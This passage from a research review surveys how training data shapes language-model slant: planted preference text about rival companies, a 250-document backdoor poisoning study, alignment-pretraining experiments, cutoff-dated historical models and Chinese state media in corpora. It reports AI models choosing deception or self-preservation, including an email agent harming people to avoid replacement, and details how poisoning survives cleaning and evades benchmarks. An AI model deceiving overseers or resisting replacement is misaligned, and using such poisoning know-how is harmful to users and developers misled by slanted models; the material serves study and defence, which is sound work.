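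These texts marked the speakers as user and assistant, which a developer could easily search for. Graf and colleagues therefore repeated the 0.1% test without the markers, leaving only a plain question followed by a plain answer. The largest base model still gained 18.2 points, but the effect vanished after SFT, when the model scored 0.3 points below the clean model. This version matters most for curation because ordinary articles don't have chat markers either.

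A likelihood score is a limited measure of what users would see. It compares only two one-sided sentences, but an assistant might well answer that both companies make good cars. It also ignores margins, so a sentence slightly more probable than its reverse counts as much as one a thousand times more probable.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as persistent. Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if they can still measure it after post-training, and the effects in Graf and colleagues' three smallest models would meet that definition. The results do conflict for larger models. Zhang and colleagues found preferences that survived in models with up to 7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues found almost none left at 709 million and above.

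The dose can't explain this difference, because Zhang's text had a clearer effect with what seems to have been a much smaller dose per pair. Graf's largest model was trained on about 52 million planted tokens about a single pair of companies. Zhang's models were trained on 100 million, but these seem to have covered all 100 pairs, or about a million tokens each. (The team lists seven poisoned versions of each model, and its other attacks account for six, which leaves one for all the pairs.) DPO doesn't explain the difference either. Graf and colleagues did not use it, so it can't have removed their effect, and Zhang and colleagues measured a preference both before and after it.

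The format of the planted text is a more plausible explanation. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its planted text but tested the fine-tuned models in a new chat format, so some of the drop may come from the change of format rather than a change in what the models had learned. Zhang's planted text came in five formats, which may have taught the models a preference that did not depend on any one of them. Graf's results only partly support the format explanation. In the largest model, text with chat markers left more of a trace than text without them, but in the two smallest models the plain text left the most.

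The teams also used different clean data for post-training. Zhang and colleagues used two older collections of helpful and harmless answers, and newer example answers may override pretrained preferences more thoroughly. To separate these explanations, someone would have to plant text in one model and apply each team's post-training to a copy of it. Until then, Graf's result is the better guide to a current open pipeline because it comes from Olmo 3's own data, but the models tested are far smaller than any commercial assistant.

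### Two hundred and fifty documents

Graf and colleagues argue that their inclusion rate is high enough to matter, because earlier work found that a small number of planted documents is sufficient. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is that earlier work, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

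Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

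The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when it planted examples in fine-tuning data. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

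Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported that some backdoors planted in pretraining do. The number of documents needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a fine-tuning attack in which the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack usually needed about 1,000 of them. In its summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic wrote that it was still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

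### Why a trigger is a special case

A backdoor can be cheap because nothing else in the corpus competes with it. Training pushes the probability of a continuation towards q, its share of the relevant documents. Suppose that *a* ordinary documents support the planted side, *b* support the other side, and an attacker adds *n*. Then

q = (*a* + *n*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

A made-up trigger phrase appears in no ordinary document, so *a* and *b* are both zero and q equals 1, however large the rest of the corpus is. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. For the dam, *a* and *b* are both 5,000, so adding 250 documents about jobs raises the share about jobs from 50% to 51.2%. If the corpus, including its documents about the dam, were ten times larger, the same 250 would raise that share to only 50.1%.

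Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor when a model was fine-tuned on them alone, but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. With only the poisoned examples, the model could link the bad behaviour to any of their features. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so adding them singles out the trigger. Clean text about a dam doesn't help someone plant a slant in this way, because documents about the villages compete directly with the planted ones.

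Experiments without triggers show this competition. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on text that included false statements. The models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when a tenth of the text was false, and in 27% to 33% when half of it was. Adding more documents also has diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), further training on invented facts led an 8-billion-parameter model to accept 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Both papers used models that were already pretrained, so the figures might differ for models pretrained from scratch with the false text.

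Yet Graf's results suggest that a small amount of planted text can sometimes instill a general preference too, at least in a base model. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and gained 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 and gained 11.1. The shares differ by a factor of ten, but the amounts of planted text are similar and so are the effects. At the next rate up for each model, the gains are again similar, at 18.6 and 17.6 points from 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens. Other pairs of models match less well, and since model size varies along with the share, this is only a rough check. But the results look more like Souly's pattern than the competition argument would lead us to expect.

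A likely reason is that the planted text had little competition. The web contains a great deal about Boeing and Airbus, but probably few passages that ask which is better for cargo and then answer in one sentence. The test questions had the same narrow form as the planted ones, so that form may have worked a little like a trigger. Text planted to slant a model's open-ended answers about a dam or a war would have to compete with everything else written on the subject. It would face less competition where little else has been written, as with an obscure company or in a small language. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about languages with few web pages.

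False medical claims may need little planted text even though medicine is well covered. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and Alyakin, 2025) reports that adding even a small amount of false medical information to a popular training dataset led to harmful models. A preference or a false claim therefore doesn't always need a large share of the corpus. The amount needed depends on how much other text covers the same point and how closely the user's question resembles the planted text.

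For the same reason, the 250-document figure doesn't apply to comments that favour a company. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting 250 comments into the corpus would mean trying to post on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens and a comment has about 50, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much planted text. The lowest dose tested on Graf's largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. Planting that many would mean trying to post on about 8 million pages, and the resulting preference almost disappeared after SFT.

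### What cleaning and testing would catch

A slant can survive rewriting that removes most backdoor triggers. Some developers have a model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, and the model keeps the meaning of a text but drops what looks like noise. When Graf and colleagues rephrased documents this way with GPT-4o mini, trigger strings survived in 6.7% of documents and random characters in 1.2%, but the claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

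Ordinary tests of a model's ability are also unlikely to reveal a slant. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on eight standard benchmarks. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. In a smooth, idealised model, replacing a small share ε of the clean data with other text shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Training on clean data minimises the overall error, and the error curve is flat at its minimum, so this shift reduces general quality only in proportion to ε².

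A preference between two companies is normally not at such a minimum, so it can shift in proportion to ε. In this idealised case, planting a tenth as much text would cut the slant to a tenth and the general damage to a hundredth. Real models fit the theory only loosely. In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, the damage followed a fractional power of ε that changed with model size and training time. They also used much larger shares of poisoned text than backdoor studies do. They measured only general quality, so the comparison with a preference is an inference from their proof.

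### Adding text and reweighting it

All of these experiments added new text to the corpus, and most of it was false or unsupported. For example, one of Graf's planted answers states that most top cargo airlines fly only Boeing aircraft. The added text was also highly repetitive. If the planted answers were about as long as the published examples, each of the 40 about a pair of companies must have appeared more than 20,000 times in the largest model's training data at the 0.1% rate. Someone who suspected a slant towards Boeing could find the planted passages by searching the corpus for text that names both Boeing and its rival.

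The developer could raise the share of dam documents that are about jobs from 50% to 71% by dropping or repeating existing documents, without writing any. An outsider, such as a commenter or a network of propaganda sites, would have to get 7,500 new documents into the corpus to do the same, and could not remove the documents about the villages.

The results on planted text therefore don't show how well curation would work. A curator has far more control over the proportions of the training data, but works with ordinary articles, which rarely state a preference as bluntly as a planted answer does. The nearest comparison is Graf's test without chat markers, in which SFT removed the effect in the larger models. But the planted text made up at most a thousandth of all training tokens, and the existing text about the companies remained in place. Curation could change most of what a model reads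 about a subject, and only experiments that alter much more of the training text can test the effect of that.

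## Removing and adding text on one subject before training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed far more of the training text than the experiments with rival companies did. They removed text on a single subject for one model, almost a tenth of the corpus, and for others they added new text on that subject at ten times the highest rate in those experiments. This tested both exclusion and upsampling on models that then went through identical post-training.

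### AI behaviour as a test of framing

The subject is how AI systems behave. The web has a lot of text about this, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on models that deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model that has read mostly about misbehaving AIs, and is then told that it is an AI, will predict that it will misbehave too. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what the developers or users intend, such as by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

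This tests framing because the model cannot learn as a fact whether "an AI" would deceive its developers. The two sets of added documents describe similar situations but differ in what the AI does and why. They associate the same subject with different attributes, much as documents about a dam can associate it with jobs or evictions. The test then names the subject, in words such as "You are an artificial intelligence", and measures which attributes the model associates with it. The dam analogy is limited because a slant about AIs affects the model's own choices, while a slant about a dam would affect what the model tells users.

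All the models had 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test's format. The main comparison has four versions. One trained on the original corpus. For the filtered version, the team used a word list to flag 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, then replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others. The other two trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, which showed AIs behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

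Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always has a practical benefit, such as survival or more resources.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from blog posts, essays and podcasts. For each one, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts badly and about as many in which it acts well. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film synopses. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook. The team produced no documents for these held-out questions, so they test whether the effect reaches situations the added text did not cover.

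### Filtering against upsampling

Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late, either during midtraining or in a billion extra tokens after it. These versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the others. The table shows the percentage of the time each version chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question. "Covered" questions are those with matching documents.

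| Version | Base, covered | Base, held-out | After post-training, covered | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
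| Good examples in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Good examples at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

In the base models, filtering lowered the rate on covered questions from 45% to 31%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Both effects extended to the held-out questions. Adding bad examples throughout training raised the rate by only six percentage points on covered questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples works far better than removing bad ones.

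The comparison is uneven, however, because the filter removed much more than bad examples. The team designed it to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled as showing hostile AIs or similar beings, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. It removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". Technical terms like "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers. The deleted documents included a news report about a university discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. In the dam example, this would be like deleting nearly everything about dams, whether it described jobs or evictions. Someone with a covert aim would remove only one side's accounts, and no version of the model was trained on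 data filtered that way.

Removing text on the subject seems to have left the model with vague rather than favourable expectations of AIs. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model answered closer to chance than the unfiltered one and scored higher on undesirable traits such as manipulativeness. The filtered model may have avoided many misaligned actions in the main test because they involve plain deceit, which ordinary text about people already presents as wrong.

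The 45% for the unfiltered model is also an unreliable baseline. This model had the strongest tendency to pick an option for its position, regardless of its content. Because the team presented every question in both orders, this tendency pulls the score towards 50%, and it may explain part of the gap between 45% and 31%. Each version also comes from a single training run, which cost about $35,000. The team measured how much the scores varied with prompt wording, but could not measure how much they vary between runs.

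The effect of the good examples is large and appears in every version that had them, so chance is a less likely explanation for it. The examples were probably so effective because they closely matched the test. Each covered question had about 2 million tokens of documents on nearly the same situation, and the web probably has very little about, say, an AI deciding whom its successor should obey. As with the planted comparisons between companies, there was little other text on the exact point that the test measured. If all text about AI counted equally, the effect should have been modest, because the added pretraining documents came to 5 billion tokens, only about a tenth of the total when combined with the roughly 46 billion tokens of pretraining text that the filter flagged.

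More loosely related text lowered the rate far less than the documents about specific situations. In separate midtraining runs, Tice and colleagues added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The team suggests that the effect was smaller because most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't apply an example from a friendly adventure to a high-stakes decision. Either explanation implies that generally approving text slants a model less than text that addresses the questions users will ask.

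Filtering also added little once the good examples were included. The base model trained with both filtering and good examples chose the misaligned action on 4% of covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples alone. After post-training, the model with both did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%.

### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on the example answers and preference pairs published for Olmo 3, but left out its reinforcement learning. After post-training, the version with good examples throughout kept about 60% of its advantage over the unfiltered one. The planted preferences for companies mostly faded in the larger models, but they came from a tenth of the dose and a few repeated answers rather than millions of distinct documents.

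The advantage of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. The remaining advantage depended on the instructions before the question. It was still about 10 points when these included "You are an AI assistant".

Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 13% in the version that had good examples throughout, and from 6% to 24% in the version that had them only in midtraining. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the subject of the safety examples in the post-training data, which deal mostly with harmful requests and toxic language and very little with an AI's own deception or pursuit of power. The experiment shows that a slant can survive post-training that isn't aimed at it. Post-training on the same subject might remove much more. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers did not add these documents, chose the misaligned action on 15% of covered questions,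 about as few as the best of these versions.

After post-training, the version with bad examples throughout unexpectedly chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, on 27% of covered questions compared with 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour gives a model a more distinct representation of it, which post-training can suppress more easily. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate had already dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, while the share of bad examples stayed the same, and the team can't explain that drop. When the bad examples came only in midtraining or at the very end, the models remained about 10 points worse than the unfiltered one. Someone who fills a corpus with one-sided text therefore can't assume that the finished model will lean the same way, since the result may depend on when in training the text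 appears.

Tice and colleagues report that midtraining alone gives most of the benefit of good examples. In the base models, it gave the full benefit with a tenth of the synthetic text. After post-training, the result depended on the prompt. With no instruction, the midtraining version kept about half of the improvement, 11 of 22 points. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, it kept 20 of 24. Adding the documents at the very end kept 20 of 22 points even without that instruction. Geodesic Research, which led the work, has since announced that it is moving away from full pretraining runs.

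This greatly reduces the resources needed to produce a slant. A developer could train a finished base model on another billion tokens instead of reworking the main corpus. But an inspector with access to the training data would have far less text to search.

Standard tests of ability would do little to reveal such changes to the training data. The average score on seven of them was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and between 45% and 47% for the three with good examples. The version with good examples throughout lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, but even the team, which knew what it had changed, could not tell how much of the drop was ordinary variation between runs.

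The team also tested whether further training would bring the original behaviour back. After another 729 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, the models' rates were about the same as after post-training. But when the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four main versions became broadly misaligned, and no choice of pretraining data gave consistent protection.

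### Beyond the multiple-choice test

A choice between two written options does not show what a model would bring up unprompted. The held-out questions are also fairly close to the added documents, because the same model wrote them in the same format and they cover the same kinds of risk. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a stronger model and on less similar tasks.

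The researchers took a base model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on the same amount of the bad examples, and left a third copy unchanged. They then gave all three reasoning training, using SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, but no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copy trained on good examples ranked first and the one trained on bad examples ranked last, as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original experiment.

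The ranking did not hold in other settings. The copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. These included tests of deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use and of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. On the other two, the copy with good examples did better once and the copy with bad examples did better once. The three copies also did not differ consistently when they acted as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

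However, the copies trained on each set of documents matched or outperformed the untouched copy in every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient, however the AIs in them behaved. Media researchers would call this agenda-setting without framing, because the model became more attentive to the subject without adopting the text's view of it. If that held for other subjects, adding thousands of favourable articles about a dam might make a model more likely to discuss the dam's effects, including the evictions. The result comes from one model and a modest amount of text, and the reinforcement learning that followed may have hidden an earlier effect.

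Later training can also strengthen what earlier documents taught. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two accounts of an assistant's values. Both said it preferred certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained this by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The team generated documents discussing each account, trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing the cheese preferences.

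The copy trained on documents about affordability then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the fine-tuning chats about cheese. Anyone who inspected only the fine-tuning data would have found opinions about cheese and nothing to explain a political preference. But a search of the midtraining data would have found the values, because a large number of documents stated them openly.

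The method also worked on agents, where OpenAI had found no clear effect. In one test, an email assistant learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm to prevent it. One model with 32 billion parameters acted harmfully in 68% of cases before the training and 5% after. It was trained first on documents explaining the principles it should follow, then on conversations that applied them. Neither stage alone reduced harmful behavior nearly as much. OpenAI's later training was unrelated to alignment, so the model had little occasion to use what the documents described. This difference may explain the conflicting results, although in one of Li and colleagues' two models, enough fine-tuning with written-out reasoning did about as well without the documents.

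### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

None of these experiments removed an account so completely that the model could not express it. Historical language models come closer, because their developers leave out everything written after a certain year. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from before 1931.

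If the exclusion is complete, TypewriterLM can't describe the First World War, and talkie can't describe the Second. They also lack later explanations of things already known. Reference works from just before 1914 describe Alsace as part of Germany and often blame the disease beri-beri on a fungus, when its cause is a poor diet. A model trained only on such works would repeat these accounts confidently, with no sign that others exist.

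Levine and colleagues measured the loss by training a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference in scores. The rest may come from the mix of subjects in old books and from errors in scanning them.

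A user can sometimes supply what the corpus lacks. Models trained on pre-1931 text, written before digital computers existed, produced a few correct Python programs when the prompt included several others as examples, though most were only one line long. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The examples made this possible, so the user had to know what was missing.

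Instructions and fine-tuning do not reproduce the effect of leaving text out of pretraining. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, told GPT-4o that a passage came from a book published in the early twentieth century and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to estimate when prose was written dated most of the continuations to around the twenty-first century, even when the prompt contained twenty examples. When a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 wrote the continuations, the program gave them nearly the same dates as the real text.

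Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on period passages was enough to mislead this program, but expert readers did better. Asked to find the authentic passage among four, they picked it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time. Training a model to avoid a subject therefore differs from never training it on the subject, because the model may still have knowledge that a persistent tester could find.

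### How much later text gets in

Historical models are also a test of how thoroughly anyone can exclude a subject. Luo and colleagues measured this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025. They gave the model a short description of each event with its year and calculated how improbable it found the text:

bits per byte = −ln *P*(text) / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes).

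Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and dividing by the length makes short and long descriptions comparable. If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the score is 1. A less expected description of the same length, with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, scores 1.5. For historical models, the average score begins to rise around the cutoff year and stays higher afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary modern model, it is nearly flat and falls slightly for recent decades. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, using nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, and it was especially steep for the 1950s and 1960s.

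An average can rise even if the model has learned about a few later events, so Luo and colleagues also asked directly about 1,744 events. The better-informed of TypewriterLM's two assistant versions gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of events before the cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% is only weak evidence that the corpus is clean, because the model also failed to recall most events from before the cutoff. Talkie's finished version scored 34.5% on events before its cutoff and 0.0% on later ones, yet its developers report that it has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

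Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records. The catalogue may date a journal or other series by its first volume, so a series that began before 1913 could bring in later volumes too. Levine and colleagues list other routes, such as modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Newer software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert modern facts. Someone who tried to remove every mention of a flooded village could similarly miss some in a footnote, a catalogue or a misdated report.

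### What post-training brings back

Modern text can also get into a historical model when it is turned into an assistant, because there were no chatbot conversations in 1913 to train it on. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference training with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finally fine-tuned the model on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that modern feedback inevitably affects the model's behaviour. After this process, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in numbered or bulleted lists, like web articles.

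There is less sign that post-training restored missing facts. In tests by Luo and colleagues, talkie's recall of events before its cutoff rose from 2.9% for the base model to 34.5% for the finished assistant. Its recall of later events rose only from 0.3% to 0.9%, under a looser standard that did not require the right year. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the model getting better at answering questions. This fits preference training, in which a judge chooses among answers the model itself has written. A judge with information about the evicted villagers could reward answers that mention how dams harm people, but this alone would be unlikely to teach the model the villages' names.

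Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. They accepted an example answer only if all its words appeared in the historical passage it came from or on a short list of function words, such as "the" and "this". They still don't rule out that modern values got in. A date after 1913 is easy to recognise, but to find a modern attitude, someone has to ask the model the right question and judge the answer. Underwood and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked three experts whether passages were plausible for 1914. The experts found the task hard and often had to do research, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate.

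### Broad gaps and narrow ones

The gaps in talkie and TypewriterLM are easy to notice because users know that the missing decades happened, and almost any question about modern life reveals the gap. A model trained without only the accounts of evictions for one dam would sound modern, answer other questions normally and score as well on general tests as a model trained with them. A state that keeps one event out of its press could produce a gap like this in any model trained on that press.

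Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, offers some evidence on how far such a gap is confined to what the training data left out. Lüshi-1840 is a classical Chinese model trained on books that Liu selected as written before 1840. Liu tested it on a chronicle of the Qing dynasty that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927, which covers events before and after the cutoff. To allow for passages that are hard for any model to predict, Liu divided the model's surprisal by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. This relative surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while the ratio was about 1 for four modern models.

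Liu then trained two smaller models on nearly identical corpora. One corpus stopped at 1840, and the other also had 34 million characters (2.7% more) of later court records and books. The added text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models diverged from the 1820s on, when the court records begin. For every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, their surprisal differed by at most 2%, so a test on text from that period would not have shown that one model lacked the records.

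Even a test on the right period can miss the difference. Educated men in imperial China had a courtesy name, which others used instead of their given name. Liu tested whether the models could match people with their courtesy names. For people born in 1840 or later, both smaller models were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The court records seldom mention courtesy names, so adding the records made no difference to this test.

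Developers can also overlook a large gap in their own corpus. Liu's first corpus was also meant to run up to 1840. Liu used a common shortcut, dating each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. Text from the Qing dynasty, which took power in 1644, made up only about 1.5% of the result. The shortcut also let in the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, because his surname matches the name of the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu found the later material when the model was given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840 and added the next one. Even the corrected corpus includes at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and none of Liu's tests on the model reveals them.

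In the equivalent test for the dam, a tester would compare a suspect model's surprisal on a court ruling about the evictions with another model's, then do the same for a report about the jobs. If the suspect model's surprisal were unusually high only on the ruling, that would suggest it had been trained on little text of that kind. But the tester would need a document about the evictions to run this comparison, and so would have to know about them already.

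## State media in training data: China and the Pravda network

A government can make a corpus one-sided without dealing with any developer, by controlling what people publish in its language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots. The paper, published in *Nature*, combines five studies of China with one of 37 other countries.

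The study tracked state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects. Its data included 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. Many of these ran in commercial newspapers as well as the party press, so readers would not necessarily recognise them as official. Another 198,872 articles came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

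### Official wording across the Chinese web

CulturaX is a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, and about 189 million of its documents are in Chinese. To find official wording in them, Waight and colleagues counted the five-word sequences in each document. If **a** and **b** are the lists of counts for two documents, their similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

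The threshold for a match was a score of 0.2. Two documents get that score if each contains 500 different sequences, once each, and they have 100 of them in common. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, the share was close to the overall rate. A model learns what to say about a subject largely from documents on that subject, so the shares among political documents matter more than the overall rate.

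Most of this text is not on official sites. Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared only some passages with an official article. Waight and colleagues think that more of the matches come from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet than from crawled newspapers that must print the scripts. Such text is hard to filter out, because a blocklist of every known government and news site would remove a lot of ordinary reporting and still leave 88% of the matches.

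A match does not prove that a page is slanted, because some pages may quote an official statement to criticise it. The paper also reports that matching documents are 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but it identified the matching documents by shared text and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When the team also used shared text to identify documents matching Wikipedia articles, the ratio fell to about 12.

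### Phrases the models had memorised

Developers of commercial models do not publish their corpora and may have filtered out official text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised any official text. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

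Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. The official phrases were no easier to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single ending in CulturaX, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The models could also complete some passages that the team had chosen at random from widely printed scripts, so the models had probably been trained on official text. The test can't show how much, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

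These models include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. The researchers have since repeated the test on 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their project website, reports that newer and larger models memorised more, though changes in method may explain part of the increase. The researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment, and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also accepted a match anywhere in the output rather than only at the start. They rescored the old answers in the same way, but these were shorter and so had fewer chances to match.

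### A model trained on scripted news

To find out whether official text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had read very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three Chinese corpora:

- scripted news
- unscripted news from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
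- a random sample of CulturaX, matched by length, without documents that resembled state-coordinated ones

To save computing power, the team trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, then fine-tuned all the saved versions on the same 6,706 example instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that these versions could answer questions.

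The team asked every version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received the same fine-tuning but no extra pretraining, and picked the one more favourable to China. A score of 50% would mean the extra text made no difference. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also raised the score, but by less.

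The score measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model that was always very slightly more favourable would score 100%. The answers to one question, after 64,000 examples, give a better idea of the size of the change.

| Added text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
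| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

The model trained on scripted news reproduced the party's definition of democracy, though its output did not include a made-up event. This is close to what Entman meant by framing.

The random web text is a baseline for the change that any additional Chinese text would produce. Scripted news had a larger effect, so training in Chinese cannot be the whole explanation. Unscripted news is a stricter comparison because it covers similar subjects in the same years and comes from newspapers under the same state control. The extra effect of scripted articles therefore can't be due only to news style or general subject. However, the team matched topics only by broad categories, such as business and finance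 or local politics, so the scripted articles may still have covered party leaders more. This comparison also doesn't measure whatever slant state control gives to both kinds of news.

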